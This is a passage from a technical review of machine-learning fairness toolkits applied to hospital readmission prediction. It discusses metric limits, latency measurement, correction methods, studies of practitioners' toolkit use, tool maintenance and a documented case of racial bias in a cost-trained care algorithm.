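This formula reproduces the figures for the synthetic, diabetes and NHIS data to within about 0.001, using only the AUC and the base rate. By the same formula, no model can reach the limit of 0.70 unless the outcome occurs in at least 21% of people. With a base rate of 11%, even a perfect model with an AUC of 1 would have a correlation of only 0.54. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the low diabetes figure to the model's weak ranking, but the rarity of readmission accounts for a good part of it.

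The comparison of average score with average need has a similar flaw. When need was measured by the illness index, the model seemed to overestimate it in all five racial groups, by 0.12 to 0.22. The index ranges from 0 to 7 in these data and averages 0.99. Dividing it by 7 to fit a scale from 0 to 1 gives an average need of 0.14, while a calibrated model's average score would be 0.30. Even a calibrated model would therefore appear to overestimate need by 0.16 because of the choice of scale. Differences between groups could still be informative, but the limit of ±0.10 has no clear meaning unless score and need share a unit.

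### A model that knows nothing

A readmission model that gives every patient a score of 0.05 would meet all four binding headline limits. No perturbation changes its output, so its PSS is zero. Its AUC is 0.5 in every subgroup, so the AUC gap is zero. It has no scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so its largest TFR is zero, and it runs almost instantly. Its calibration error of about 0.06 is also acceptable. Only the rank correlation after perturbation and the explanation consistency would be a problem, because neither has a meaningful value when all the scores are the same.

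*Instability Floors* (2026), which audits AI agents that make clinical decisions, makes the same point about measures of disagreement: a policy with a disagreement baseline of zero can still be consistently wrong.

A hospital would catch this model by looking at its overall AUC, and Bellibatlu and colleagues intend their tests to supplement accuracy figures, not replace them. But the same tendency affects real models. When the outcome is rare, a less informative model gives scores closer to the base rate, so fewer patients score near 0.5, which can lower both PSS and TFR. A developer could therefore improve a RISED report by making the model worse. Requiring a minimum AUC, or a minimum benefit at the threshold the hospital plans to use, would prevent this.

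### How far the verdicts can carry a decision

An earlier version of the paper stated that a model that fails RISED should not be deployed. The default limits can't support that rule, because a good model can fail and a constant one can meet the headline limits. The framework is easier to defend if users treat the limits as adjustable, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend. They call the defaults starting points, let users change all of them in the software, and say that hospitals should recalibrate them against what happens after deployment. For the synthetic patients, the choice of limit changes the PSS result, which fails at 5%, would be inconclusive at 6.5% and would pass at 7.5%.

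Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their intervals for the diabetes data are too narrow for the same reason as Fairlearn's, and they advise users to resample whole patients instead of single stays. The intervals also assume that future patients come from the same population as the test set. The framework handles only yes-or-no outcomes and has not been tried on neural networks. It also cannot assess information missing from the record, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks sicker than the test results suggest.

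Most importantly, nobody has validated RISED prospectively by checking whether models that pass cause fewer problems in use than models that fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues intend the battery to be run before a silent trial, in which a model scores live patients without affecting their care. Their next priority is to test RISED on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, and its emergency department counterpart. Those records contain two versions of the diagnosis codes, which would allow a realistic test of encoding stability, and triage ratings, which could serve as an independent measure of need.

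There is no sign yet of a later version of the paper by Bellibatlu and colleagues, or of independent use. In early July 2026, its Hugging Face page listed no linked models, data sets or applications. The code is public under a permissive licence, so another group could repeat the diabetes analysis with a threshold that flags 18% of patients and see whether the model still passes the encoding stability test.

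## Measurements of latency and running time

"Deployment latency" can mean the time a model takes to return a score (inference latency), the time a fairness correction (such as a separate threshold for each subgroup) can add to each decision, or the time an audit takes. Audit time matters when the audit covers millions of people. AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas report none of these times.

### Why a mean misleads

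Suppose the hospital's system answers 980 of 1,000 calls in 10 milliseconds (ms) but takes 5,000 ms for the other 20, perhaps because it has to fetch records from another hospital. The mean is

(980 × 10 + 20 × 5,000) / 1,000 = about 110 ms,

although no call takes anything like 110 ms. The 99th percentile, the time that 99% of calls don't exceed, is 5,000 ms. A limit of 500 ms on the mean, like the one in RISED, would pass this system even though one call in 50 takes five seconds.

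*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a list of 28 tests for systems in live use at Google, asks teams to watch for both sudden and gradual slowdowns. It doesn't name a percentile, so a team could pass by tracking the mean. It suggests breaking the times down by code, data and model version, but not by user group. A separate test covers differences in predictions between groups. The overall score is the lowest of four section scores, so good fairness testing can't make up for poor monitoring. But a team could skip the latency test and still get six of the seven points for monitoring, and the paper calls any overall score above five exceptional.

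Industry speed benchmarks are stricter. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes the original MLPerf design, which counted a server's throughput only while it answered within a limit of 15 to 250 ms, depending on the task. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, sets its limits for one large language model at the 99th percentile, so in interactive use the first piece of the answer has to arrive within two seconds for 99% of requests. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical driving tasks.

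Such extreme percentiles take many calls to measure. Even if every test call met the limit, the hospital would need 299 independent calls to be 95% confident that at least 99% of calls would meet it in use. For 99.9%, it would need 2,995.

The gap between typical and slowest response times varies a lot between systems. *GDEV-AI* (2026) timed image classifiers on two server processors and found hardly any gap. On the newer processor, one model had a median latency of 24.8 ms and a 99th percentile of 25.0 ms. MLCommons found a much larger gap for a model that predicts whether a user will click on an item. On two graphics processors, the mean was 86 ms and the 99th percentile was 285 ms, far above the benchmark's limit of 80 ms. On eight, the mean was 60 ms and the 99th percentile was 82 ms. The graphics processors spent only 26 ms of that 60 ms mean on calculation, and the rest was queueing,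 data transfer and other overheads. A hospital that timed only the model's calculation could miss more than half of a delay like this.

### Do some groups wait longer?

Direct measurements of latency by race, sex or age seem to be lacking, but some systems need more computation for some people than for others. The click model processes each user's history, and by MLCommons's formula, doubling a history of 7,000 items roughly triples the computation. A hospital model that processed entire medical records might likewise be slowest for older patients. A readmission model with a fixed list of features needs about the same computation for everyone, although fetching those features may take longer for some patients.

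Some neural networks save time by stopping early when they are confident. If such a network is less often confident about one group, that group will wait longer. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) found that stopping early reduced the equalized odds gap by 74.5% compared with always running the whole network, and lowered accuracy by less than 1.7%. *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) proposes another method of this kind but leaves its effect on social bias for later research.

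An overall percentile can hide a difference between groups. In the readmission test set of 1,500 patients, suppose 30 calls take 5,000 ms, 5 of them for the 1,000 patients in subgroup A and 25 for the 500 in subgroup B. The 99th percentile is 10 ms for A and 5,000 ms for B. None of the toolkits can time the calls, but if the hospital logs the times itself, Fairlearn's MetricFrame can summarise them:

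```python
def p99(_, ms):
    return np.percentile(ms, 99)

mf = MetricFrame(metrics=p99, y_true=ms, y_pred=ms,
                 sensitive_features=race)
```

### What a correction needs at decision time

Some corrections require data that the live system may not have. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer sets a threshold for each subgroup to equalize a rate, such as the true positive rate, across subgroups. It therefore requires the patient's subgroup for each decision. Delaney and colleagues note that AIF360's methods for setting group thresholds have the same requirement.

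Suppose the hospital uses this correction to raise B's true positive rate from 40% to A's level of 50%. If race is missing from the live record for a fifth of B's patients, and the system applies the old threshold to them, B's rate will be about 48%. If the discharge system never receives race, the 10-point gap returns, regardless of what the audit reported.

ThresholdOptimizer can also randomise decisions. If one threshold finds 40% of B's returning patients and a lower one finds 60%, the software can reach 50% by using each with a probability of one half. A patient who scores between the two thresholds then has a 50% chance of getting a place. If a nurse ran the model again for that patient, the decision would change half the time. Storing the first decision would prevent this, but the hospital would still have to explain to patients why their places depended on chance.

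OxonFair, the toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, avoids the need for group data at decision time by training a second classifier to estimate each person's group. It sets thresholds for the estimated groups, but uses validation data with the true groups to check that the correction works. In a neural network, the two classifiers can share the same internal features B(x). If f is the score for the outcome, g the estimated group membership and t the list of thresholds, the rule is to select a person when f(x) − t·g(x) ≥ 0. Both f and g are linear in B(x), so

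f(x) − t·g(x) = (w_f − t·w_g)·B(x) + (b_f − t·b_g),

where the w's are weights and the b's are constants. The right-hand side is a single linear layer. The developers can therefore merge the two classifiers before release, and the final network needs no group data and no second calculation.

The correction still depends on an estimate of race or sex, and it may stop working if the link between that estimate and the true group changes. *LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020), a paper on LinkedIn's fairness toolkit, warns that inferring such attributes is sometimes impossible or ethically inappropriate.

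Most corrections add little time to a decision. Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGuard*, timed three of them on a random forest. One sets thresholds for each group, and another, called reject option, changes decisions close to the threshold. Their own method, BiasGuard, swaps a person's protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, BiasGuard averages the original score with the scores of similar synthetic people from the other group. These are the total times in seconds to score each data set:

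| Data set | Records | No correction | Group thresholds | Reject option | BiasGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 20,798 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 60–63 |
| Surgery | 14,635 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 44–45 |
| Recruitment | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11–12 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 9 | 11 | 25 | 97–100 |
| COMPAS | 7,217 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 21–24 |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe BiasGuard as 11 to 31 times slower than the uncorrected model, which comes to about 3 ms per record on every data set. A doctor wouldn't notice this delay. They say that using fewer synthetic people reduces it, but going from eight to two on the Adult data set saved only 3 of the 100 seconds. The totals don't show whether a few people wait much longer than the rest, which matters because BiasGuard does its extra work only for people whose decision depends on their race, sex or age.

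Group thresholds, the fastest correction, reduced the average odds gap on COMPAS from 0.135 to 0.044 but increased it on Adult from 0.057 to 0.141. BiasGuard reduced the gap on both datasets, to about 0.09 on COMPAS and 0.05 on Adult. Like ThresholdOptimizer, BiasGuard needs the protected attribute for every decision. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) measured even smaller delays for text classifiers, with corrections that added 0.14% to 1.19% to the running time.

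### How long mitigation takes to build

The largest timing comparison measures the total time to prepare the data, train the model and adjust its output. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, presented at the SIGMOD database conference in 2022, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) compared 18 variants of 13 mitigation methods with an ordinary logistic regression. They used up to 31,000 rows of the Adult data and 2 to 10 features, and subtracted the ordinary model's time from each result. They took some of the code from AIF360, but they note that the toolkit can't compare methods on efficiency.

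Post-processing methods were generally the fastest, and extra features didn't slow them down, but their accuracy was 2–5% lower on average than that of other methods with the same fairness target. Methods based on causal models were much slower, and the running time of several pre-processing methods seemed to grow exponentially with the number of features. That would be a problem for hospital records, which can have hundreds of features.

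This ranking could mislead a hospital that cares about delays at discharge. Post-processing is quick to build, but it adds a step to every decision and often requires the patient's demographic group as an input. A method that takes hours to train may produce an ordinary logistic regression that runs as fast as any other.

More recent papers also report wide differences in how long models take to build. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), two methods added almost nothing to training time, two roughly doubled it, and two that generate synthetic data had overheads dozens of times higher. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that LAFTR, an adversarial training method, needed far more computation than simpler methods but did not outperform them. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) suggests using training time to choose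 between methods with similar results.

The number of groups can matter more than the choice of method. Delaney and colleagues timed OxonFair and Fairlearn's reduction method on the Adult data, using a laptop:

| Racial groups | Fairlearn reductions | OxonFair, after 0.6 seconds of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 25.0 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 4 | 28.4 seconds | 0.79 seconds |
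| 5 | 47.0 seconds | 42.9 seconds |

OxonFair tries combinations of thresholds, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. Adding a fifth group made it 54 times slower. If a sixth slowed it by the same factor, the search would take about 40 minutes, which is tolerable once but not for every combination of race, sex and age.

A hospital may also want to compare several trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains one model whose trade-off the user can set later, at a cost of 36% more training time on average. On one employment data set, this took 4.25 seconds, compared with 353 seconds to train 100 separate models. (The paper's text gives these times as 3.53 and 425 seconds, but its own table shows that the two figures are the wrong way round.)

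### Audits of millions of records

LinkedIn built its fairness toolkit, LiFT, because its data sets were too large for the existing tools. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi say that AIF360 was designed for a single machine and that Fairlearn and Aequitas seem to have been too. LinkedIn spreads its data over many machines and retrains its models regularly, so it wanted an audit that would run as part of the same process.

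LiFT uses Apache Spark, a system for dividing work among computers. It loads only the columns an audit needs (identifier, label and score) and joins them to a separate table of protected attributes. Spark then reduces the joined data to small summary tables, from which one machine calculates most of the metrics. For significance tests that shuffle the data many times, LiFT draws a random sample and runs the test on one machine. Dividing these tests among many machines made them slower, and a sample of about 100,000 records gave enough statistical power.

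LinkedIn deployed LiFT on three models, with data sets of about 28 million, 3.5 million and 23 million records. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi also tested it on the Adult data, copying test records to reach 10 million. Calculating 18 metrics took roughly a tenth of the computing resources needed to score the test data, and far less than training. About half of the time for the metrics was spent joining the protected attributes.

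LiFT's developers didn't time the other toolkits, so their results don't show how large a data set has to be before a single machine can't process it. The limit is probably high for basic rates, since a score, a label and a group for each of 28 million people take up about 0.7 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. LiFT's stronger advantage is that it runs where the data are already stored. However, its sampling can leave too few members of small subgroups to measure reliably. A group that makes up 0.01% of 28 million people has 2,800 members, but a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 10 of them.

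The readmission data are tiny by comparison, and any of the three toolkits can handle them on one machine. But the hospital may face the same joining problem if it keeps race and scores in different systems. In one LinkedIn deployment, a model seemed biased against people of "unknown" gender in one country because LinkedIn had very few people there recorded as male or female, and a faster audit would have produced the same misleading result.

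### Does latency belong in a fairness tool?

One view is that a fairness tool should not measure latency, because latency is an engineering matter and the hospital's engineers can time the whole system themselves.

The opposing view is that if a correction can't run in production, the audited figures describe a system that nobody will use. The same applies when engineers change a model after the audit to make it faster. Zhang and Chu cite research in which pruning, the removal of parts of a network, created or worsened gaps between groups. Breck and colleagues note that developers often calculate features with flexible but slow code during training and with separate, faster code in live use. If the two give different values, the audit covers the wrong inputs. Breck and colleagues call the test for this mismatch perhaps the most important on their list, and it was among the tests that teams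 carried out least.

Delays can also change decisions. If the discharge system stopped waiting after two seconds and treated a missing score as no flag, the 25 slow calls in subgroup B from the example could remove up to 25 of the subgroup's 70 flags. Its selection rate would then fall from 14% to as low as 9%, but an audit of scores calculated in advance would still report 14%.

The engineering view is right about where to measure latency, and a timing function in Fairlearn would add little. But the audit should cover the complete system's decisions, as the other view holds. The hospital should run that system in a silent trial, with its real time limits and missing attributes and with any correction switched on, and record the decision for every patient, including those who receive no score. All three toolkits can audit those decisions without new features.

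## Interviews, surveys and code-repository studies of toolkit use

A toolkit with the right functions helps the hospital only if its analysts find the toolkit, choose a suitable metric and explain the result to the people who approve the model. Researchers have studied these steps by interviewing practitioners (people who build or test machine learning models at work), watching them use a toolkit on a set task, and counting activity in the toolkits' public code repositories. The main interviews with toolkit users date from 2022 or earlier, before Fairlearn had bootstrap intervals, so they can't show whether anyone uses them.

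### What practitioners ask for

Holstein, Dudik and colleagues published the first large study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, in 2018, the year Dudik founded Fairlearn. They held 35 interviews about the needs of commercial product teams and surveyed 267 practitioners. They found that fairness research addressed only some of the problems these teams faced, and warned that toolkit designers often started from the algorithms they had rather than from what users needed.

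Lee and Singh compared the features of six toolkits and asked practitioners what made toolkits hard to use. They interviewed people who had already dealt with fairness problems, then surveyed a larger group to test the answers. According to Thirunahari, they found that practitioners had trouble finding a suitable toolkit, learning it, adapting it to a particular use and fitting it into an existing pipeline. Toolkits also gave little help with choosing a metric. The output could overload readers or oversimplify the results, and colleagues without technical training needed someone to explain it. Aequitas's sample report could overload readers with its 48 verdicts and oversimplify the results with its one overall label.

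In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits very strongly influenced those decisions, but the participants' feedback showed that the design and the presentation of results needed a lot of work. Richardson and colleagues turned this feedback into a rubric for judging toolkits. The toolkits' influence can also lead to mistakes. For example, if a toolkit labels a hospital's model unfair because of its false positive rate when the hospital should be worried about missed patients, an analyst who trusts the toolkit will fix the wrong problem.

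*A Framework for Fairness* (Richardson and Gilbert, 2021) reviews what practitioners requested in earlier studies. They asked for, among other things, support for more types of model and data, several kinds of explanation, advice on what to do next, and good tutorials. They also wanted guidance for their own field and methods that work on large data sets. Several asked for help explaining fairness problems to managers, whose goals often differed from theirs.

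The review also reports that many practitioners have no access to data on race, sex or other sensitive attributes. Some who had access worried about how the public would react if they used the data, even to look for bias. Richardson and Gilbert suggest using coarser demographic information, or metrics that need none. Coarser information would let more organisations run an audit, but it can hide differences between the groups it combines. A hospital that knew only whether patients were white would not have found the difference between Asian and Black patients in the cardiac arrest data.

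The problem is wider outside medicine. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) is a case study of teams that build recommender systems, which can amplify psychological and ideological biases as well as social ones. All three toolkits need a column that defines the groups, and a streaming service is unlikely to have one for its customers' ideology.

Better charts and explanations, which practitioners often request, can make people trust a tool too much. Richardson and Gilbert describe a study in which most participants grossly overestimated what a tool could do when they picked its functions from a list. Participants who hadn't absorbed the tutorial made wrong assumptions about the data and had little confidence in their own work, but they still trusted the tool because it had visualisations and was publicly available. In another study, omitting features that users considered problematic from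 an explanation raised trust nearly tenfold.

Deng and colleagues (2022) watched industry practitioners think aloud while learning to use existing fairness toolkits. They also ran an anonymous online survey to check how widely their findings applied. The participants knew that their own expertise was limited and wanted help from specialists in the field where the model would be used. Deng and colleagues concluded that toolkits should help users avoid common mistakes and work with people in other roles.

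One mistake that appears in this line of research is changing the problem to suit the software. For example, a hospital might want to know how soon each patient will return, but use a yes-or-no label at 30 days because most parity metrics are designed for one. A patient who came back on day 31 would then get the same label as one who never did. The audit could be correct for the new problem but provide little information about the original one.

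### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360 and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. Each received a notebook containing patient data and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to know whether machine learning could predict readmission within 30 days. The participants described how they would investigate, and the researchers supplied ready-made code when someone wanted to explore the data.

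The 20 experienced participants did this task with the toolkit they knew. The 10 beginners first did it without a toolkit. They then had a tutorial on either AIF360 or Fairlearn and did a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services. The sessions produced about 37 hours of recordings.

Before the tutorial, the beginners didn't consider on their own whether the model's output might be unfair. Afterwards they discussed possible gaps, compared metrics and considered ways to reduce unfairness. Balayn and colleagues count this as a benefit of the toolkits. But nobody did the second task without a tutorial, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a long conversation about harm. One beginner said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

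The toolkits also had a drawback. Some participants took them at face value, applying every available metric without considering what it meant or accepting a model once some arbitrarily chosen figures looked good enough. The number fell with experience:

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| A lot | 11 | 2 |

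These groups are small. An exact test comparing the least and most experienced groups gives a p-value of about 0.08, so even that difference might be due to chance. The researchers also had to judge from interviews who was being uncritical. The pattern is plausible, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to practitioners in general.

Participants' choice of metrics also seemed to depend on how they had learned about fairness. All ten who had been in contact with researchers (seven) or with teams from several disciplines (three) chose metrics to suit the use of the model. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about its meaning. This doesn't prove that contact with researchers makes people more careful, because careful people may be more likely to seek it out.

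Even some of the most experienced participants relied on flawed intuitions, such as the belief that removing records with missing values always improves a model. When Balayn and colleagues asked about the limits of fairness metrics and mitigation, only 20% of participants mentioned that the data might change after release. Such changes are a standard problem in machine learning and a serious one for a readmission model.

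A box-ticking audit can be better than no audit. The beginners in this study often would not have checked for unfairness otherwise, and even a superficial table of subgroup rates can reveal a large gap. The danger is that managers may later treat the table as permission to release the model. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox." The interviews can't show how often managers treat audits this way, because they were about an imaginary hospital and no real model was awaiting approval.

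Participants' answers suggest why better software might not prevent harm. Participants often said that the people who commissioned a model had the final say on its release, and very few worked in organisations with clear responsibility for preventing harm. A data scientist in that position could audit a model correctly and still be unable to act on the results. One participant saw a practical objection to post-processing, because if the company admitted changing a model's outputs, the public might conclude that it was adding bias on purpose.

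Recruitment probably affected the results as well. Balayn and colleagues found volunteers through personal contacts, social media and the toolkits' own chat channels, and these volunteers typically wanted to learn about harms or help science. They are probably more interested in fairness than the average data scientist. If so, other data scientists may be more likely to use toolkits uncritically, or not to use them at all.

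### What experienced Fairlearn users choose

Pandey (2022), in *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners*, looked more closely at which functions people picked. Balayn supervised this bachelor's thesis, and its 29 interviews appear to come from the same project, so they shouldn't count as a separate sample.

Of ten experienced Fairlearn users, six said they would use its metrics on the task. Between them they named only five of the 17 metrics that Pandey counts in the package. Four each chose selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and false negative rate, and the other two chose demographic parity difference. Of the remaining four users, three preferred the general metrics in scikit-learn, and one thought a doctor might know best which metric to use.

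All five chosen metrics depend on the decision threshold, and none measures calibration. This supports the argument for adding calibration to Fairlearn's standard output. If even experienced users tend to stay with a few familiar rates, they probably won't write their own calibration function. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from six people working on one task.

Five of the ten participants said they would use one of Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms, and three of those five named ThresholdOptimizer. That method requires each patient's group at decision time, but the task ended before the model went into use, so participants had no reason to find out whether the hospital could supply this information.

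Convenience strongly influenced the choice of toolkit. Six of the Fairlearn users praised how well it fits with scikit-learn, and five mentioned the weekly calls in which the community answers questions. One user, when asked why they hadn't chosen AIF360, replied, "Have you ever tried to import data into AIF360?" But Balayn and colleagues found that people gave compatibility with their existing code as a reason for choosing either toolkit, often without knowing the other one, and found no notable difference in how the two groups of users thought about harm.

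The two analyses give different impressions of teamwork. Pandey reports that all the experienced Fairlearn users said they would involve specialists at many stages. Balayn and colleagues, looking at the whole group, found that most people didn't describe making much effort to reach the relevant people. It is easy to say in an interview that you would ask a doctor, so researchers would have to follow a team through a real project to find out who actually does.

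### How many tools are still maintained?

A hospital that chooses a toolkit also depends on someone to maintain it. In a study of the sustainability of open-source fairness projects, Mim and colleagues classified 32.2% as active and 62.7% as inactive. The owners of the other 5.1% had archived them, which makes the code read-only. The paper gives the number of projects as 50 in the abstract and 61 or 62 in the text, but the percentages match 19, 37 and 3 projects out of 59.

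Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) sorted 62 tools by their features in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* and also found that 32% were active. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) gives the count as 20 of 62. These figures agree closely partly because the papers draw on overlapping lists of tools, so they amount to one finding.

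The two studies define "active" differently. The sustainability study requires at least one code change in the previous six months, while the feature study requires one in the previous year. In May 2026, AIF360's latest code change was about six months old, which made it borderline under the first definition and active under the second.

The sustainability study by Mim and colleagues also applied its definition indirectly. It trained a classifier on 1,003 other repositories, using features such as the numbers of contributors, code changes and resolved issues, and then used it to decide which fairness projects were active. The study reports that active projects have significantly more contributors and code changes than inactive ones, but this finding is partly circular because the classifier relied on those numbers. More surprisingly, the longest gap without a code change didn't differ significantly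 between the two groups.

According to the study's abstract, 53% of projects become inactive within their first three years. This may be the most alarming figure for a hospital, since a clinical model can easily stay in use for longer than that. But the percentage depends on how the calculation treats projects less than three years old, which can't yet have survived that long.

The true share of maintained tools may be lower than a third. The researchers searched GitHub and kept only the top ten results for each keyword, a method that tends to find well-known projects and miss obscure ones. Inactive tools may still work, however. The formula for a selection rate won't change, so an old package may keep giving correct answers until an update to Python or another library stops it from running.

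A toolkit's popularity is a poor guide to how well it is maintained. AIF360 had 838 forks (copies that other developers make to build on) and Fairlearn had 418, but of the two, only Fairlearn has regular releases. Across all the projects, the number of forks did not differ to a statistically significant degree between active and inactive ones (p = 0.08). Industry produced 43% of the projects, universities 40% and individuals 17%, and the industry projects generally had the most consistent activity.

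None of these counts measures how many audits were done. Developers can star or fork a project without running it, and an automated system may download the same package every time it tests code. About 700 such downloads a day would account for AIF360's 21,000 a month. An organisation's private audit might not appear on GitHub at all.

The feature study better shows what the field has chosen to build. Of the 62 tools, 30 only detect bias and 32 also reduce it. Classification is supported by 52 tools, while only ten handle language models or other text models. Among the tools that calculate something, 82% are for general use, although practitioners often ask for help with their own field. One exception is fairMLHealth, which is for healthcare.

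Tools that offer guidance without calculations, such as the ethics checklist Deon, make up a quarter of the active tools and 11% of the inactive ones. Mim and colleagues attribute this scarcity to weaker demand, because guidance is more abstract. But interviewees who already have dozens of metrics keep asking which one to use, which suggests that they do want guidance. A checklist is also quicker to write and easier to maintain than a statistical package, so the effort involved doesn't obviously explain the shortage.

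### Two lists of gaps

Practitioners and technical evaluators describe rather different problems. The first column of answers below covers the obstacles Lee and Singh found, the requests Richardson and Gilbert collected, and the interviews by Balayn and colleagues. The second covers the toolkits' documentation, the experiments and the timing measurements.

| Gap | What practitioners report | What technical evaluations find |
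|---|---|---|
| Choosing a metric | Too many choices and too little guidance | Metrics conflict, so the choice can decide the result |
| Explaining results | Colleagues and managers can't follow the output | Little attention |
| Fitting into a pipeline | Hard to connect with existing code and data | Packages use different formats and names |
| Missing demographic data | Often prevents an audit | Can also stop a correction from working in live use |
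| Large data sets | A concern for some teams | Some companies need distributed software |
| Threshold sensitivity | Not a listed gap | Can reverse the direction of a gap |
| Sampling uncertainty | Not a listed gap, though some experts use tests | Can produce large gaps by chance |
| Encoding stability | Not a listed gap | No test in the three toolkits |
| Need alignment | Indirect, through requests for specialist help | No test in the three toolkits |
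| Inference latency | Not a listed gap | No measurement in the three toolkits |

The clearest overlap is over metrics. Practitioners want to know which ones to use, but conflicts between them make it hard to choose. A toolkit could at least have users specify whether a flag helps or harms the person flagged, then show the relevant error rate first. This would meet a common request without requiring new metrics.

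Both lists also include missing demographic data. Practitioners mostly describe lacking the data for an audit, while the technical problem is lacking them when a corrected model is deployed.

Of the practitioners' concerns, scale is the closest to latency, but teams that complain about scale usually mean that the analysis is slow, not the live model. Interviews with data scientists might not reveal a doctor's complaint about waiting for a score.

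Practitioners do not report problems with thresholds, encoding or latency, which could be evidence that these problems matter less in practice. Practitioners know their own work, and maintainers who use limited resources on problems nobody reports may neglect the ones that stop people from using the toolkit. This is a reasonable argument for fixing data import before adding a new robustness test, especially in a package with few maintainers.

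What participants reported is weak evidence that the technical gaps are harmless, because people tend to report difficulties they notice. They notice when data won't load because the work stops immediately, but if a laboratory changes its units and the model's scores shift, the software still runs and the table still looks normal. The study tasks also gave participants little chance to encounter these problems. The data were already in the notebook, nobody had to retune a threshold after a budget cut, and no live system needed a score.

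Closing the technical gaps could also make the practitioners' problems worse. RISED adds ten measures, each with its own limit, to a field whose users already feel overwhelmed by choice. Its pass and fail verdicts would be easier to explain to a manager than a table of rates, but also easier to accept without thought. AIF360 and Fairlearn don't issue verdicts, yet 12 of the 30 people in the study by Balayn and colleagues took the toolkits' output at face value. Nobody in that study used a tool with pass marks, so it is unclear how much pass marks would add to the problem.

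A small change to the same readmission task would provide some evidence on both points. Researchers could record some patients' HbA1c in millimoles per mole and the rest as percentages, and give half the participants a toolkit that issues verdicts and the other half one that doesn't. They could then count how many in each group noticed the mixed units before recommending the model.

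## Deployed systems that failed, and what a toolkit audit would have reported

Documented failures offer some evidence of whether using a fairness toolkit would have prevented harm, because investigators have sometimes published enough figures to work out what AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas would have reported before release. Interviews can only show how people use the toolkits.

### A care programme that selected patients by cost

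The case closest to the readmission model is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the score at a large academic hospital, using 2013 to 2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software scored each patient every year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra-care programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

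The score was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained it to predict medical costs. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse blood sugar control and more severe kidney disease. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to getting care, such as transport and child care, and to mistrust and bias between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. This is label bias, a systematic difference between groups in how well the label reflects what it stands for.

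A selection-rate audit would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favored Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so their selection rate was about 4.5%, compared with 2.8% for White patients. They were selected more often because they were considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.20 for White patients. Their average costs were also higher, but by much less than the difference in illness would suggest.

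Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a programme without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Separately, they trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels. The table gives the Black share of the top 3% under each rule, with selection rates and Aequitas verdicts calculated from it (White patients are the reference group):

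| Selection rule | Black share of those selected | Selection rate, Black | Selection rate, White | Ratio | Verdict at τ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.59 | Unfair |
| Simulation without the bias | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 6.42 | Unfair |
| New model trained on cost | 14.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.21 | Fair |
| New model trained on chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 2.69 | Unfair |

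Only a model trained on cost passes, and cost is the label that caused the problem. A hospital that used selection rates to choose between the two new models would have picked the one that was worse for Black patients.

Aequitas would also have reported each group's share of all flags. For the commercial score, the ratio of the two groups' shares is 17.7 / 82.3 = 0.22, which would have been a correct warning of bias against the smaller group. But small groups nearly always fail that metric, so an analyst would have had good reason to ignore the warning.

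Checking calibration against the cost label wouldn't have helped. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and costs were also close in the top 5%. Error rates based on cost would have had the same weakness, since a very sick patient with low costs counts as a correct negative. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that standard parity checks could not have flagged this model, but a comparison of selection rates would have flagged it as unfair to White patients. That could be worse than no warning, because equalising selection rates would have taken places from Black patients.

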